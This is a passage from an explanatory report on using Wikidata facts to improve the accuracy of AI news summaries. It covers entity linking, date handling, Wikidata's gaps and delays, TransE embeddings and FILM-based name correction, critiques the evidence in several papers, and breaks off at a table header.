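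The tests also differed. The BBC used paid versions of at least three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which would tend to make the later results worse. The organisers of the second audit also had to choose their questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned stories that were still developing. That would tend to make the later results better.

Neither audit provides a human error rate, because neither mixed in answers from journalists given the same questions under the same conditions. The 20% therefore does not show how much more often an assistant makes a serious error than a reporter would. The reviewers also worked for news organisations, which have an interest in how AI companies use their articles. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between them, but the reviewers still knew that every answer came from an AI.

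The results apply to assistants that companies have since replaced or updated. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the international audit and had moved to GPT-5 by 16 October 2025, five days before the EBU published the results. The EBU and BBC do not appear to have repeated the audit in 2026, so there is no comparable figure for current models.

A smaller test from August 2026 had more favourable results, but it measured a different ability, spotting foreign propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes how the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question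 asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot recognised the falsehood.

The chatbots mostly corrected the false stories and did better than both the search engines and the AI summaries that appear above search results. This shows that they can reject a false claim in a question, but it does not measure how often they get a name or date wrong in an ordinary answer. The EBU and BBC considered including Google's AI summaries in 2025 but left them out because Google often showed none for questions about current news.

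## Finding the Wikidata facts that bear on an article

Before a system can add Wikidata facts to a summary, it must identify which of more than 120 million entries the article is about. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, use a BBC story about a fire as their main example. The article says a crew is still at "Plasgran in Manea Road, Wimblington". The reference summary says the fire damaged a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire, but the article mentions neither plastics nor Cambridgeshire.

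### From a name to a set of facts

A system can find the missing details in four steps:

1. **Detect the names.** A program marks "Plasgran" as an organisation and "Wimblington" as a location.
2. **Link them.** It matches each name to a Wikidata entry.
3. **Collect the one-hop facts.** These are the triples that start at the linked entries, such as (Plasgran, industry, plastic recycling) and (Wimblington, historic county, Cambridgeshire).
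4. **Narrow them down.** It keeps the few facts that matter to the story.

Dong and colleagues used a commercial Google service for the first two steps. Linking has to match different names to the same entity. The United States alone appeared as 18 different names, from "U.S.A." to "'Merica".

Wikidata entries help with this by listing alternative names. *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (2024) gives the example of San Francisco, whose entry also lists "SF" and "The City by the Bay". Entries can also have a short description. San Francisco's is "consolidated city and county in California, United States". A linker typically collects every entry that could match a name, then compares the descriptions and facts with the words around the name in the article. This comparison can show whether "Mercury", an example from Zhou and colleagues, means the planet or the metal.

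Dates can rule out some candidates. *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025) checks each candidate against dates such as a person's birth or an organisation's founding. Someone born in 2001, for instance, can't be the minister in an article from 1998.

The operators of Wikidata's new search service for AI developers also recommend two separate steps, searching by meaning to find the right entries and then querying the graph for the facts, according to heise online's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*.

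### Shared names and new people

Place names are a common source of linking errors. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which turned obscure Wikidata facts into test questions for language models, lists many ambiguous names. "Norwich" can be a city in England or a town in Vermont, "Putnam" can be a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida, and "Maritime Museum" can be a museum in Jakarta, San Diego or Greenwich.

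A linker that prefers the best-known candidate will usually be right. But if it links a story about Norwich, Vermont, to the English city, the facts it collects will describe the wrong place, and the summariser might add "Norfolk" or "United Kingdom" to the summary.

People who have only just become newsworthy may have no Wikidata entry. Zaporojets, Daza and colleagues (2025), in *EMERGE*, matched new Wikipedia passages with the changes they required in Wikidata. One passage was about Adam Peters, who had worked in American football since at least 2009. He was missing from their Wikidata snapshot of 1 January 2024 and appeared in the following weeks, when he moved to the Washington Commanders. The snapshot covered only entities that also appeared in Wikipedia, so he may already have had a Wikidata entry but no Wikipedia article.

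A linker should return no match for someone like Peters. If it picks another person with the same name, the summary may give Peters that person's age or nationality.

Even a perfect linker can't link a name that has no entry, and *CADEL* (2026) gives an idea of how often entries are missing. Its annotators linked names in official Japanese documents by hand, and found a suitable entry for 5,760 mentions and none for 1,620 (22%). Some of the matches were to a related entry rather than the exact one. Counting each distinct name once raises the share without an entry to about 38%, because the missing names tended to appear less often. The rate for English-language news could be quite different.

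### How many missing names the facts supply

Dong and colleagues measured how often one-hop facts contain the names used in a reference summary. They linked the names in each article and its reference summary to Wikidata, then checked the article and the collected facts for each entity in the reference. In XSum, 59.9% of the locations in the references were absent from the article.

They also used a subset of about 103,500 CNN/Daily Mail articles, roughly a third of the dataset, in which the reference summary mentions at least one location that the article does not.

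| Where a location could be found | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail subset | Average number of facts, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article only | 40.1% | 52.3% | None |
| Article and one-hop facts | 59.8% | 65.4% | 790 |
| Article and facts within two hops | 60.2% | 66.1% | 5,365 |
| Article and facts within three hops | 60.3% | 66.2% | Not given |

The first hop through Wikidata's links supplied almost a third of the locations missing from XSum articles, while the second added very little. In principle, a second hop can be useful because it lets a system get from Barack Obama to his birthplace, Honolulu, and then to Hawaii.

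If each reference contains one location, one-hop facts would supply a missing location in about one article in five, or one location for roughly every 4,000 facts. The second hop would require more than a million additional facts for each further location.

Even one hop produces far more text than the article. The average of 790 facts counts only those that start from places, and including people, organisations and other entities raises it to 1,837. At an average length of 7.8 tokens, 790 facts take up more than 6,000 tokens, roughly ten times the length of an average XSum article. Current language models can accept that much text, but they still have to find the one or two useful facts.

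A developer can narrow the facts with a simple rule, such as keeping only those about locations, or train a model to choose. Training is difficult because nobody has labelled which facts a journalist relied on. A system could treat a fact as useful whenever it contains a name from the reference, but this can be misleading. For example, an article might mention a footballer born in Leeds, and the reference might say that a match took place in Leeds. The birthplace fact contains the right city but is not evidence of where the match was played. Coverage therefore includes cases where the right name is available but the facts don't justify using it.

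The results also vary by type of entity. The last column of this table is 100% minus the two published shares.

| Entities in XSum references | In the article | Only in the one-hop facts | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 40% | 19% | 41% |
| People | 29% | 8% | 63% |
| Organisations | 40% | 13% | 47% |
| Events | 21% | 12% | 67% |
| Works of art | 32% | 15% | 53% |

When Dong and colleagues used Wikidata facts to correct summaries, locations improved but people and organisations did not. Locations probably do best because a village's entry normally gives its county and country, which rarely change. A person's entry may name a spouse or parents, but it is unlikely to name the defendant in a trial that the person is commenting on.

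### Using the date of the article

Some facts are true only for a certain period. If an article from 2 October 2015 mentions "the US president" without a name, the system can identify the president by linking the phrase to the office and comparing the article's date with each holder's term.

| President | Start | End | In office on 2 October 2015? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 20 January 2009 | 20 January 2017 | Yes |
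| Donald Trump | 20 January 2017 | 20 January 2021 | No |
| Joe Biden | 20 January 2021 | 20 January 2025 | No |
| Donald Trump | 20 January 2025 | None | No |

The rule is

start date ≤ article date < end date

with a missing end date treated as "still in office". It selects Obama. His date of birth, 4 August 1961, then gives his age:

age = article year − birth year, minus 1 if his birthday is still to come that year

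His birthday had passed by 2 October, so he was 2015 − 1961 = 54. For an article from July 2015, his age would be 53, because his birthday had not yet come.

Without the dates, the system has several names for the same office and no way to choose between them. If it uses the current holder, a summary written in December 2026 will name Donald Trump as president in 2015. If it calculates Obama's age from the current date, the result will be 65. Dong and colleagues had this problem with office-holders in their own study, where their version of Wikidata listed Joe Biden as president although XSum's articles end in 2017. Their knowledge was too new for the articles, whereas the knowledge behind PEGASUS's "Vice President Joe Biden" was too old.

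Wikidata stores dates as "qualifiers" on a fuller version of each statement, which *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) distinguishes from the direct triple. Direct triples are simpler to collect and turn into text, but a system that uses only those loses the dates.

Wikidata's editors can also rank one statement above others by marking it "preferred", but this is not a reliable substitute for dates, because a preferred statement may be more precise than the others without being more up to date. In *WiDiff*, Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) found that only 4% of preferred statements came with a reason for the ranking. Where there was a reason, it was that the value was the most precise in 62% of cases, the most recent in 22%, and currently valid in 6%.

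End dates come in several forms too. To find expired facts, Zaporojets and colleagues had to look for nine kinds of date, including "end time", "date of death", "discontinued date" and "date of official closure". A program that checks only "end time" will treat some expired facts as current. A missing end date is ambiguous, since an official may still be in office or the editors may not have recorded the departure.

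### Missing and wrong entries

Wikidata is less useful for news than its size suggests. Cortés and colleagues processed its full edit history up to June 2025, which covered 120.8 million entries. About 45 million of these were scholarly articles and 8 million were astronomical objects. Another 36 million had fewer than ten changes to their facts. That left 31 million, or about a quarter. Some of the sparsely edited entries may still be useful for articles about a village or a minor official.

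A Wikidata entry can exist but lack a fact that a summary needs. In *No Need to Be a Know-It-All*, Qudus, Pokharel and colleagues give the example of Anne Frank's family. Their extract from Wikidata has entries for her parents, Edith and Otto, but lacks family links that a short Wikipedia passage supplies. They used programs to extract such links from text and add them to knowledge graphs, which improved several automatic fact-checkers by up to 0.24 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. The gain suggests that missing facts had limited the checkers' performance, although some of the added facts could be wrong.

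Wikidata's gaps are uneven. Nwachukwu and colleagues compared its entries for oil paintings by how specific, well-sourced and well-connected they were. They classed the entries for 48% of the Brazilian paintings as sparse, compared with none for the French paintings. The study did not cover news, but if news topics show similar differences, a summariser would get less help with stories from countries that Wikidata covers poorly.

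Other entries are wrong or out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* checked obscure Wikidata facts against Wikipedia and other sources. All the entries for where a river ends passed, as did about 95% of those for founding years. Only 75% of the entries for organisations' founders passed, 50% of those for screenwriters and 25% of those for company headquarters. For instance, Wikidata still placed Roku in Los Gatos, although the streaming company had moved to San Jose in 2019.

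These rates are rough because they are based on only about 120 manual checks across all types of fact, and some failures came from ambiguous questions rather than errors in Wikidata. The researchers also chose obscure facts on purpose, so the entries for well-known politicians are probably better. Still, the pattern is similar to the coverage results, in which geography did best. Facts such as a river's course rarely change, so they go out of date less often than facts such as a company's location, which editors may not update after a move.

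### The delay between an event and its entry

Wikidata receives between 300 and 1,100 edits a minute, according to Cortés and colleagues, but any particular entry may still be out of date. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (2022) points out that editors often create entries in a single effort and then leave them untouched for months or years. It also notes that many applications use a downloaded copy of the database, which gets older until someone replaces it. A summariser using such a copy can therefore give an outdated fact that editors corrected months earlier.

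Prominent events can reach Wikidata quickly. The collision of two aircraft at Tokyo's Haneda Airport on 2 January 2024 had an entry within five weeks, the longest period that Zaporojets and colleagues examined after each snapshot. Research cited in *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025) found that Wikipedia editors typically begin updating a person's article on the day that person dies. Wikidata may be slower, and both projects may be slow to update entries for people who attract little attention.

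Zaporojets and colleagues also report that events such as Brexit can appear in Wikipedia's text months or years before they enter Wikidata. They leave measuring this gap to future research. Part of the gap is not a delay, because Wikipedia discussed Brexit long before the United Kingdom left the European Union.

*WikiBigEdit* (2025) started with the edits, using 10,409 questions about dated facts that editors had added or changed. Most concerned recent events, but many concerned older facts, so editors are filling old gaps as well as recording news. None of these studies gives a typical delay in days for the facts that news summaries use most, such as a new minister's appointment.

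### Background without the news

Even a complete and current Wikidata entry would leave out much of what a news article reports. Wikidata stores lasting facts about people, places and organisations, and has entries for some major events, but most fires, trials and speeches have none. When an event does change an entry, the edit may not show what happened. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Event-Driven Changes in Wikidata Entities*, Vandák and Anjomshoaa used a list of events from other databases to explain such edits.

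The Wimblington fire shows what background facts can and cannot add to a summary. The BBC's reference summary begins with the latest development, "An investigation has begun", but the article that Dong and colleagues print does not mention an investigation. Wikidata could supply "Cambridgeshire" and "plastic recycling", but the fact that investigators were looking into the cause would have to come from another news report.

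## Building Wikidata knowledge into the model

Once a program has linked the names in an article to Wikidata, developers can pass the facts to a summariser either as extra text or as entity embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent entities inside the model. An embedding is compact, since 300 numbers can stand in for hundreds of triples, but nobody can read a particular fact off the list or easily tell whether the model used it.

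*Mind The Facts* (Gunel, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a news summariser with Wikidata embeddings built in. Gunel and colleagues had presented the work at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019. The paper reports that the summariser had slightly higher ROUGE scores than a comparable system without Wikidata. It also gives an example in which, by the researchers' account, the summariser got the facts about two football managers right and the comparison system did not.

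### From links to positions

The embeddings came from TransE, a method that Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, developed to predict missing facts in knowledge graphs. TransE treats every entity as a point and every relation as a movement. If the triple (h, r, t) is true, then starting at the "head" entity h and making the movement r should lead to a place near the "tail" entity t:

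h + r ≈ t

Suppose, with invented two-dimensional coordinates, that Wimblington is at (1, 1) and the relation "county" is the movement (0, 2). Adding them gives (1, 3), where Cambridgeshire should be. The same movement takes Derby, at (4, 1), to Derbyshire, at (4, 3).

The points start at random positions, and training moves them. For each true triple, the program makes a false one by replacing either the head or the tail with a random entity. It then lowers the sum

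loss = Σ max(0, γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′))

where d is the distance between two points, h′ and t′ belong to the false triple, and γ is a margin that the developer chooses.

In an example with a margin of 1, the true triple (Wimblington, county, Cambridgeshire) fits perfectly, so its distance is 0. If the false triple has Derbyshire as the tail, its distance is 3. The loss is max(0, 1 + 0 − 3) = 0, and training leaves the points where they are. If the false triple instead has Norfolk as the tail, and Norfolk is at (1.5, 3), its distance is 0.5. The loss is then also 0.5, and training adjusts the points to separate Norfolk from the place where Wimblington's county should be.

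TransE also rescales every entity's vector to length 1, a rule the example ignores. Without this rule, training could reduce the loss just by making the vectors longer.

Gunel and colleagues applied TransE to a sample of Wikidata with 5 million entities and 25 million triples, an average of five triples per entity. At 300 numbers per entity, representing all the entities takes 1.5 billion numbers. Gunel and colleagues do not explain how they chose the sample, so readers can't know which politicians or football managers it included.

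### A separate channel for entities

The summariser is a small Transformer with two layers. It uses the embeddings in five steps:

1. An off-the-shelf program finds the names in the article and links them to Wikidata.
2. Each linked entity starts with the vector that TransE learned for it.
3. A small network converts these vectors so that the model can compare them with the vectors for the article's words.
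4. The encoder applies attention to the words and the entities in two parallel channels, then combines them by letting the words draw on the entities.
5. The decoder has an entity channel too, based on the names in the summary so far. It starts looking for names once it has produced 20 tokens.

In the last step, if the decoder has already named the wrong person, the linker will fetch that person's vector, which may cause further errors in the rest of the summary.

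The full model also replaces the standard Transformer design with one based on Transformer-XL. A standard Transformer handles text of a fixed length. Transformer-XL divides longer text into segments and reuses its internal results from one segment when processing the next. It also uses the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. Gunel and colleagues adopted it to make summaries of long articles more coherent, but they cut every article to 400 tokens, so the model received only about the first half of an average article.

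### Half a point of ROUGE

Gunel and colleagues trained and tested four systems on CNN/Daily Mail.

| Design | Entity vectors | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (baseline) | None | 33.35 | 12.47 | 30.66 |
| Transformer | Random | 33.05 | 11.54 | 30.49 |
| Transformer | Wikidata | 33.74 | 12.17 | 31.08 |
| Transformer-XL (full model) | Wikidata | 33.80 | 12.51 | 31.23 |

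The full model beat the baseline by only 0.45 points on ROUGE-1, 0.04 on ROUGE-2 and 0.56 on ROUGE-L. The summaries were about 60 to 90 tokens long and the references average 56, so the ROUGE-1 gain amounts to one extra matching word in every three or four summaries. The ROUGE-2 gain amounts to one extra matching pair of consecutive words in every 40 or 50 summaries. Gunel and colleagues report one score per system, without confidence intervals or repeated training runs.

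The best evidence that Wikidata helps is the comparison between random and Wikidata vectors in the standard Transformer. The two systems differ only in the numbers each entity starts with, and the Wikidata version scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher on all three measures. The Wikidata vectors therefore seem to contain something useful, though not necessarily specific facts. The model might benefit just from having similar numbers for all football clubs, which vectors learned from ordinary text could also provide.

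Part of this gain also offsets a loss caused by adding the entity channel. With random vectors, the channel lowered every score. With the Wikidata vectors, ROUGE-2 still stayed below the baseline and recovered only when Gunel and colleagues switched to Transformer-XL.

The paper states that Wikidata embeddings improved both designs, but it gives no ROUGE score for Transformer-XL without entity vectors. Its published scores therefore can't confirm the improvement for Transformer-XL or show how much of the full model's gain comes from Wikidata.

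Gunel and colleagues' most favourable result was on articles with more than 50 entities, where the full model beat the baseline by 0.85 points on ROUGE-1, 0.56 on ROUGE-2 and 1.08 on ROUGE-L. If entity vectors help, gains should be larger on such articles. But this comparison, too, changes the design and the entity vectors at once, so it does not isolate the vectors' effect. The paper also does not report how many articles the comparison covers.

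Both systems were also weak for their time. The full model's ROUGE-1 is almost six points below that of See and colleagues' 2017 system, which scored lower than simply using an article's first three sentences as the summary. The baseline had no way to copy names from the article. A system that already copies them reliably might gain less, or nothing, from an entity channel.

### Derby County's next manager

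The hand-checked example is a Daily Mail story from spring 2015 about Derby County, a club in the second tier of English football. Steve McClaren managed the club but seemed likely to leave for Newcastle United. Paul Clement, Carlo Ancelotti's assistant at Real Madrid, was a leading candidate to succeed him.

The baseline's summary included the claim that "Steve McClaren is a leading candidate to replace Steve McClaren", while the full model's summary had Clement as the candidate. The table lists the claims in each output, with a verdict on each as of spring 2015.

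| System | Claim | True? | What was the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | McClaren may replace McClaren | No | Clement was the candidate |
| Baseline | He is 42 | No | McClaren was in his fifties |
| Baseline | He worked mainly under Ancelotti | No | Clement did |
| Baseline | He is a "former Manchester United boss" | No | McClaren had been assistant manager there |
| Baseline | He wants promotion to the Premier League | Yes | Derby were still in contention |
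| Full model | Clement may replace McClaren at Derby | Yes | Derby appointed him in June |
| Full model | He is a "former England boss" | No | McClaren had managed England |
| Full model | He is one of Europe's leading coaches by reputation | Opinion | Derby's chief executive praised him in similar terms |
| Full model | He is currently a Real Madrid coach | Yes | He was Ancelotti's assistant |

The full model's summary is clearly better. One of its three checkable claims is false, compared with four of five in the baseline's summary. Gunel and colleagues list only two of the baseline's errors, the age and the Manchester United role, and omit the most obvious one, the claim that McClaren would replace himself.

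They are right about the age. Clement had turned 43 in January, and the BBC's *Real Madrid coach Paul Clement set for Derby County job* gives his age in late May as 43 and McClaren's as 54. But the baseline may have taken the number from the article it was summarizing. Sports Mole's *Derby County want Paul Clement to replace Steve McClaren?* calls Clement 42 and cites a Daily Mail story that closely matches the reference summary. If the Daily Mail made the same mistake, the baseline copied a wrong age and gave it to the wrong man. Giving that age to Clement would have been faithful to the article but still false.

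"Former Manchester United boss" is wrong whether it describes McClaren or Clement. McClaren worked at the club from 1999 to 2001, but as assistant to the manager, Alex Ferguson. Clement had never managed the club either.

The full model's error is similar. In football reporting, "England boss" means the manager of the England national team, but Gunel and colleagues treat it as meaning a boss somewhere in England. They describe the phrase as "too broad" and point out that Clement worked at Chelsea from 2009 to 2011. McClaren managed England in 2006 and 2007, and Newcastle United's *McClaren is New Derby Manager* (2016) uses the phrase for him.

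Clement does not fit the phrase even on the looser reading. He was an assistant at Chelsea, and the BBC's *Derby County appoint Paul Clement as head coach* calls the Derby job his first managerial role. He later worked for England, but not as a manager. The FA (2016), English football's governing body, announced in March 2016, almost a year after the article, that he was joining the under-21 team's coaching staff.

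"Former England boss" is therefore a role error. Sports Mole uses the phrase for McClaren in its account of the same story, so the original article may well have done so too. The model would then have attached a true description of one man to the other, which is an intrinsic hallucination by the 2020 definition. Knowledge about people's careers ought to prevent this type of mistake. The timing may have contributed, because "England boss" comes just before the decoder's entity channel starts, as the 17th and 18th tokens of the summary if each word and full stop counts as one.

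This error does not affect the ROUGE score. The reference summary contains none of the words "former", "England" and "boss", so the correct phrase, "former Chelsea assistant", would have scored the same.

### One example and several explanations

The improvement from McClaren to Clement did not require Wikidata. The reference summary names Clement, Derby and Real Madrid, and the article almost certainly did too, so a system could have taken every true claim in the full model's summary from the article alone. The entity channel may have helped by drawing attention to the names, but random vectors would do that too, and Gunel and colleagues do not print the summary from the random-vector version.

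Their other example shows that a change of design alone can correct a name. In summarizing a story about Nelson Oliveira, a Portuguese striker at Swansea City, the baseline called him "Wayne Oliveira". A Transformer-XL system got his first name right, though it had no entity vectors and so no help from Wikidata.

This second summary, which Gunel and colleagues call coherent, reads more smoothly but contradicts itself, since Oliveira is both out injured for four weeks and recovered from his injury. In the baseline's version, his teammate Bafetimbi Gomis is injured and Oliveira has recovered, which at least makes sense. The smoother wording may have hidden a confusion between the two players.

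Gunel and colleagues describe their fact-checking as preliminary. They also acknowledge that ROUGE does not represent factual correctness well and that their separate entity linker may lose information. They still claim that the model "respects the facts", but the only published comparison of the full model with the baseline uses one article, the Derby story, from a test set of 11,490. Even if they had picked that article at random and counted it as a complete success, one success in one attempt would be statistically compatible with a system that improves as few as 5% of summaries. They report no error rates for either system, overall or for names, roles and ages separately.

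### What the vectors leave out

TransE's design is another reason to doubt that entity vectors can correct such details. Every triple in its training set links one entity to another. A birth date is not an entity in this sense, so the vectors can't directly encode that Clement was born on 8 January 1972. The full model's summary avoids the error about his age by omitting his age.

The links have no dates either. By 2019 both McClaren and Clement had managed Derby and left. If the sample recorded those jobs, both men would have the same kind of link to the club, although only McClaren had managed it by the time the article appeared.

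This also makes people who have held the same job harder to tell apart. Suppose the graph contains both (Derby County, head coach, McClaren) and (Derby County, head coach, Clement). The sum h + r is the same point in both cases, so training pulls both men's vectors towards it. If each vector ends up within a distance ε of that point, the two are at most 2ε apart, though the men's other links, such as McClaren's to the England team, may pull the vectors away from each other.

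*Composing Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Word Embeddings* (2019) calls TransE unsuitable for relations in which one entity has several partners. One successor, TransH, transforms the entities differently for each relation, so two people can be close together for one relation and far apart for another. Another, TransF, requires only that h + r point in the same direction as the tail, which allows several tails to have different vectors, as *Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) explains. Gunel and colleagues used the original TransE.

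Even the facts that TransE learns are approximate. Bordes and colleagues tested it on Freebase, another large knowledge graph, by hiding one end of a triple and having TransE rank every entity as a possible answer. With about 15,000 entities, the right one was among the top ten in 34.9% of tests, or 47.1% once they removed other correct answers from the ranking. On 50,000 triples that TransE had seen in training, the figure was 42.7%. With a million entities, it was 34.0% on new triples, without removing other correct answers. These vectors had only 50 numbers each, so Gunel and colleagues' longer ones might store more, but they also had to cover five times as many entities as the largest test.

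The wrong answers tend to be of the right type. *Irreflexive and Hierarchical Relations as Translations* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) lists some of the highest-ranked answers. For the rapper Lil Wayne's birthplace, the correct answer, New Orleans, ranks first, followed by Atlanta, Austin and St. Louis. For positions in Costa Rica's football team, the list begins with forward, defender, midfielder and goalkeeper, and continues with the baseball positions pitcher and infielder.

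Such vectors could help a summariser recognise that a name belongs to a city or a football coach, but they are much less suited to identifying which one. They may even reinforce the kind of association that led BART to give people the wrong nationality, because a plausible wrong answer has almost the same vector as the right one.

### An earlier system with Wikipedia vectors

Two years before the paper on Wikidata embeddings, Amplayo, Lim and Hwang (2018) tried a similar idea in *Entity Commonsense Representation for Neural Abstractive Summarization*, using vectors learned from Wikipedia instead of a knowledge graph. Their add-on, Entity2Topic, combines the vectors of the entities in an article into one "topic vector". The decoder uses this vector at every step, so the entities influence what the whole summary is about.

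Entity-linking errors were a serious obstacle. In 100 texts, Amplayo and colleagues judged 29.4% of the linked entities to be correct and relevant, 13.7% correct and somewhat relevant, 30.0% correct but irrelevant, and 26.9% wrong. In one case, the linker matched "Wednesday" to the television programme *Wednesday Night Baseball*.

Entity2Topic therefore adjusts doubtful entities according to their neighbours and builds the topic vector from only the highest-weighted ones, five for Gigaword headlines and ten for CNN articles. On Gigaword, ROUGE-1 rose from 34.1 to 37.0. On CNN, it rose from 25.5 to 31.9 with the selected entities but only to 26.6 with all of them, which suggests that selecting entities matters more than adding them. These gains are far larger than those from Wikidata embeddings, but the baseline was very weak. Amplayo and colleagues also did not test random vectors, so the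 gains may come from the focus on a few names and not from knowledge in the vectors.

One of their examples supports that explanation. The text reports that the Mexican state of Jalisco will host a golf tournament in the city of Guadalajara.

- The baseline, with no entity vectors, produced "guadalajara to host ochoa tournament tournament", which is clumsy but true.
- The version that used all the entities called Guadalajara a state, although it had the city's vector.
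- The version that used only five entities wrote that a "mexican state" would host the event, which is correct.

The five did not include Guadalajara. The error disappeared because the system ignored the city, not because it had learned what Guadalajara was.

Amplayo and colleagues also had two people rank competing Gigaword headlines from first to fourth. The best Entity2Topic version had an average rank of 1.93, ahead of the human headlines at 2.38 and the baseline at 3.00. Only its lead over the baseline was statistically significant. The judges saw only the first sentence of each article, which may have put the human headlines at a disadvantage because they do not always summarise that sentence. The judges ranked the headlines by relevance and fluency, so a fluent headline with a false role or place could still have come first.

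## Supplying Wikidata facts as text and using them to correct names

People can read and check a fact written as text, unlike an entity embedding, and a model can copy names from it. Dong and colleagues tested two ways of using individual Wikidata facts. One added the facts to the end of the article before the model summarised it, and the other used facts to replace names in a finished draft. Both used T5-3B, a pre-trained encoder-decoder model with about three billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on news summaries.

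### Adding facts to the end of the article

They turned each triple into text by writing its three parts in a row, with a separator between facts. Their examples are "Simon Coveney country of citizen Ireland" and "Taoiseach subclass of prime minister". Both facts accompany a story about Brian Cowen, who is "Mr. Cowen" and "the taoiseach" in the article and "Irish Prime Minister Brian Cowen" in the reference summary. A summariser that used the second fact could explain the Irish title to foreign readers.

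The experiment used only facts about places, because those had the best coverage. It therefore did not test whether facts about the offices people hold help a model get their roles right.

Even the facts about places did not fit, because the program cut off T5's input after 1,024 tokens. If an average XSum article takes up about 550 tokens, the remaining space holds about 60 facts, or 8% of the average of 790. The program cut by length, not relevance, so it could easily remove the one useful fact.

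Dong and colleagues trained and tested T5 on XSum with four kinds of input. Two were controls, one with words drawn at random from T5's vocabulary and one with random facts. In an earlier preprint, they say that the random facts were also about places.

| Input | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article only | 43.67 | 36.25 | 23.71 |
| Article and random words | 44.40 | 36.50 | 23.72 |
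| Article and random facts | 44.59 | 36.54 | 24.11 |
| Article and linked facts | 44.83 | 36.76 | 24.15 |

Adding the linked facts raised ROUGE-1 by 1.16 points, but adding random words as a control, with no information about the story, raised it by 0.73 points, or 63% as much. The linked facts scored only 0.24 points higher than the random facts used as a second control, which amounts to one extra matching word in every 18 summaries of about 23 words each.

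The FactCC scores are even weaker evidence for the linked facts. The test set has 11,334 articles, so the full 0.44-point gain is about 50 more summaries that FactCC judged consistent, and random facts account for about 45 of these. FactCC is also unreliable on XSum and checks summaries only against the article, so it poorly measures whether the model used outside knowledge correctly.

It is unclear why random words would help. Extra noise in the input may keep a model from memorising its training examples, or the four training runs may have differed by chance. The paper gives one score for each version, but its other experiment includes another T5-3B that summarised XSum from the article alone. That model had a ROUGE-1 score of 45.14, higher than the version with linked facts. The paper does not explain why two models with the same description differ by 1.47 points, which is more than the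 effect of adding facts.

Random facts raised the FactCC score almost as much as linked facts did, so the controls don't support Dong and colleagues' conclusion that linked facts can help make summaries more consistent. The experiment also doesn't show that facts in the input are useless, because most of the facts never reached the model.

### Replacing a name in the draft

Correcting a draft avoids the length limit, because the facts stay in a separate memory. T5 first summarised the story about the fire at Plasgran in Wimblington, and then a second model, the Fact Injected Language Model (FILM), revised the result:

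1. T5 wrote "A large fire has broken out at a recycling centre in Oxfordshire", followed by details about the fire service and a road closure.
2. An entity linker recognised "Oxfordshire" as a location, and the program replaced it with a blank.
3. FILM received the article together with the sentence that contained the blank.
4. It searched its memory for a fact that fitted the blank.
5. It chose an entity, and the program put "Cambridgeshire" in the sentence.

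The corrected summary also has "plastic recycling centre" in place of "recycling centre", which matches the Wikidata fact about Plasgran's industry.

Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, describe the lookup in an earlier version of FILM. The memory groups triples by subject and relation. Each such pair, for example (Wimblington, historic county), forms a key, and the matching objects, here just Cambridgeshire, form its value. Both the subject s and the relation r have vectors, and the model combines them into a vector for the key:

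key = W · [s; r]

where [s; r] is the two vectors joined end to end and W is a matrix that the model learns. The model then turns the text around the blank into a query vector, multiplies it with every key, and retrieves the value of the key with the highest score.

Sometimes no stored fact fits. For these cases the memory contains an empty "null" fact, and the model estimates the probability λ that the null fact is the right one. It uses λ to mix two vectors:

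q = λ · c + (1 − λ) · f

Here c represents what the model would predict from the text alone, and f represents the retrieved fact. The model chooses the entity whose vector best matches q.

Suppose c gives Oxfordshire an invented score of 3 and Cambridgeshire 2, while f gives Oxfordshire 1 and Cambridgeshire 4. If λ is 0.2, Oxfordshire gets 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 and Cambridgeshire gets 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6, so the model picks Cambridgeshire. If λ is 0.9, the totals are 2.8 and 2.2, so the model picks Oxfordshire even though it retrieved the right fact.

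### What can go wrong in the lookup

The model has to learn which fact suits a blank without labels for the right ones. During training, Verga and colleagues treated a key as correct if its subject appeared in the text and its value included the hidden name. This shortcut could lead the model to treat a footballer's birth in Leeds as evidence that a match took place there.

The keys also have no dates, so a key for a political office would return several holders. This matters less for the Wimblington story because counties rarely change.

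However, the fact in that example gives Wimblington's *historic* county, which happens to match the present one. The town of Abingdon has been in Oxfordshire since 1974, but its historic county is Berkshire. A model that treated historic and present counties as equivalent would place a fire in Abingdon in the wrong county.

Verga and colleagues filled their model's memory with 1.54 million Wikidata triples, keeping only those whose subject and object appeared together on Wikipedia pages at least ten times. If FILM's memory followed the same rule, it would hold many facts about well-known places but few about local companies such as Plasgran.

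Dong and colleagues list three Wikidata facts beside the Wimblington example: Plasgran's industry, Wimblington's historic county, and the alternative name "Wimblington, Cambridgeshire". The published version labels them "Reasoning Paths", and the preprint labels them "Relevant Facts Linked". These facts show how Wikidata connects the article to the right answer, but they don't necessarily show which fact FILM retrieved.

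The correction makes the summary more accurate about the world but no more faithful in the strict sense, since the article mentions neither county.

### Places improve, people and organisations get worse

To measure accuracy, Dong and colleagues linked the names in each summary to Wikidata and compared the identifiers with those in the reference. These are the results for XSum before and after FILM revised the drafts.

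| Type of name | In the article? | T5 draft | After FILM | Change in points |
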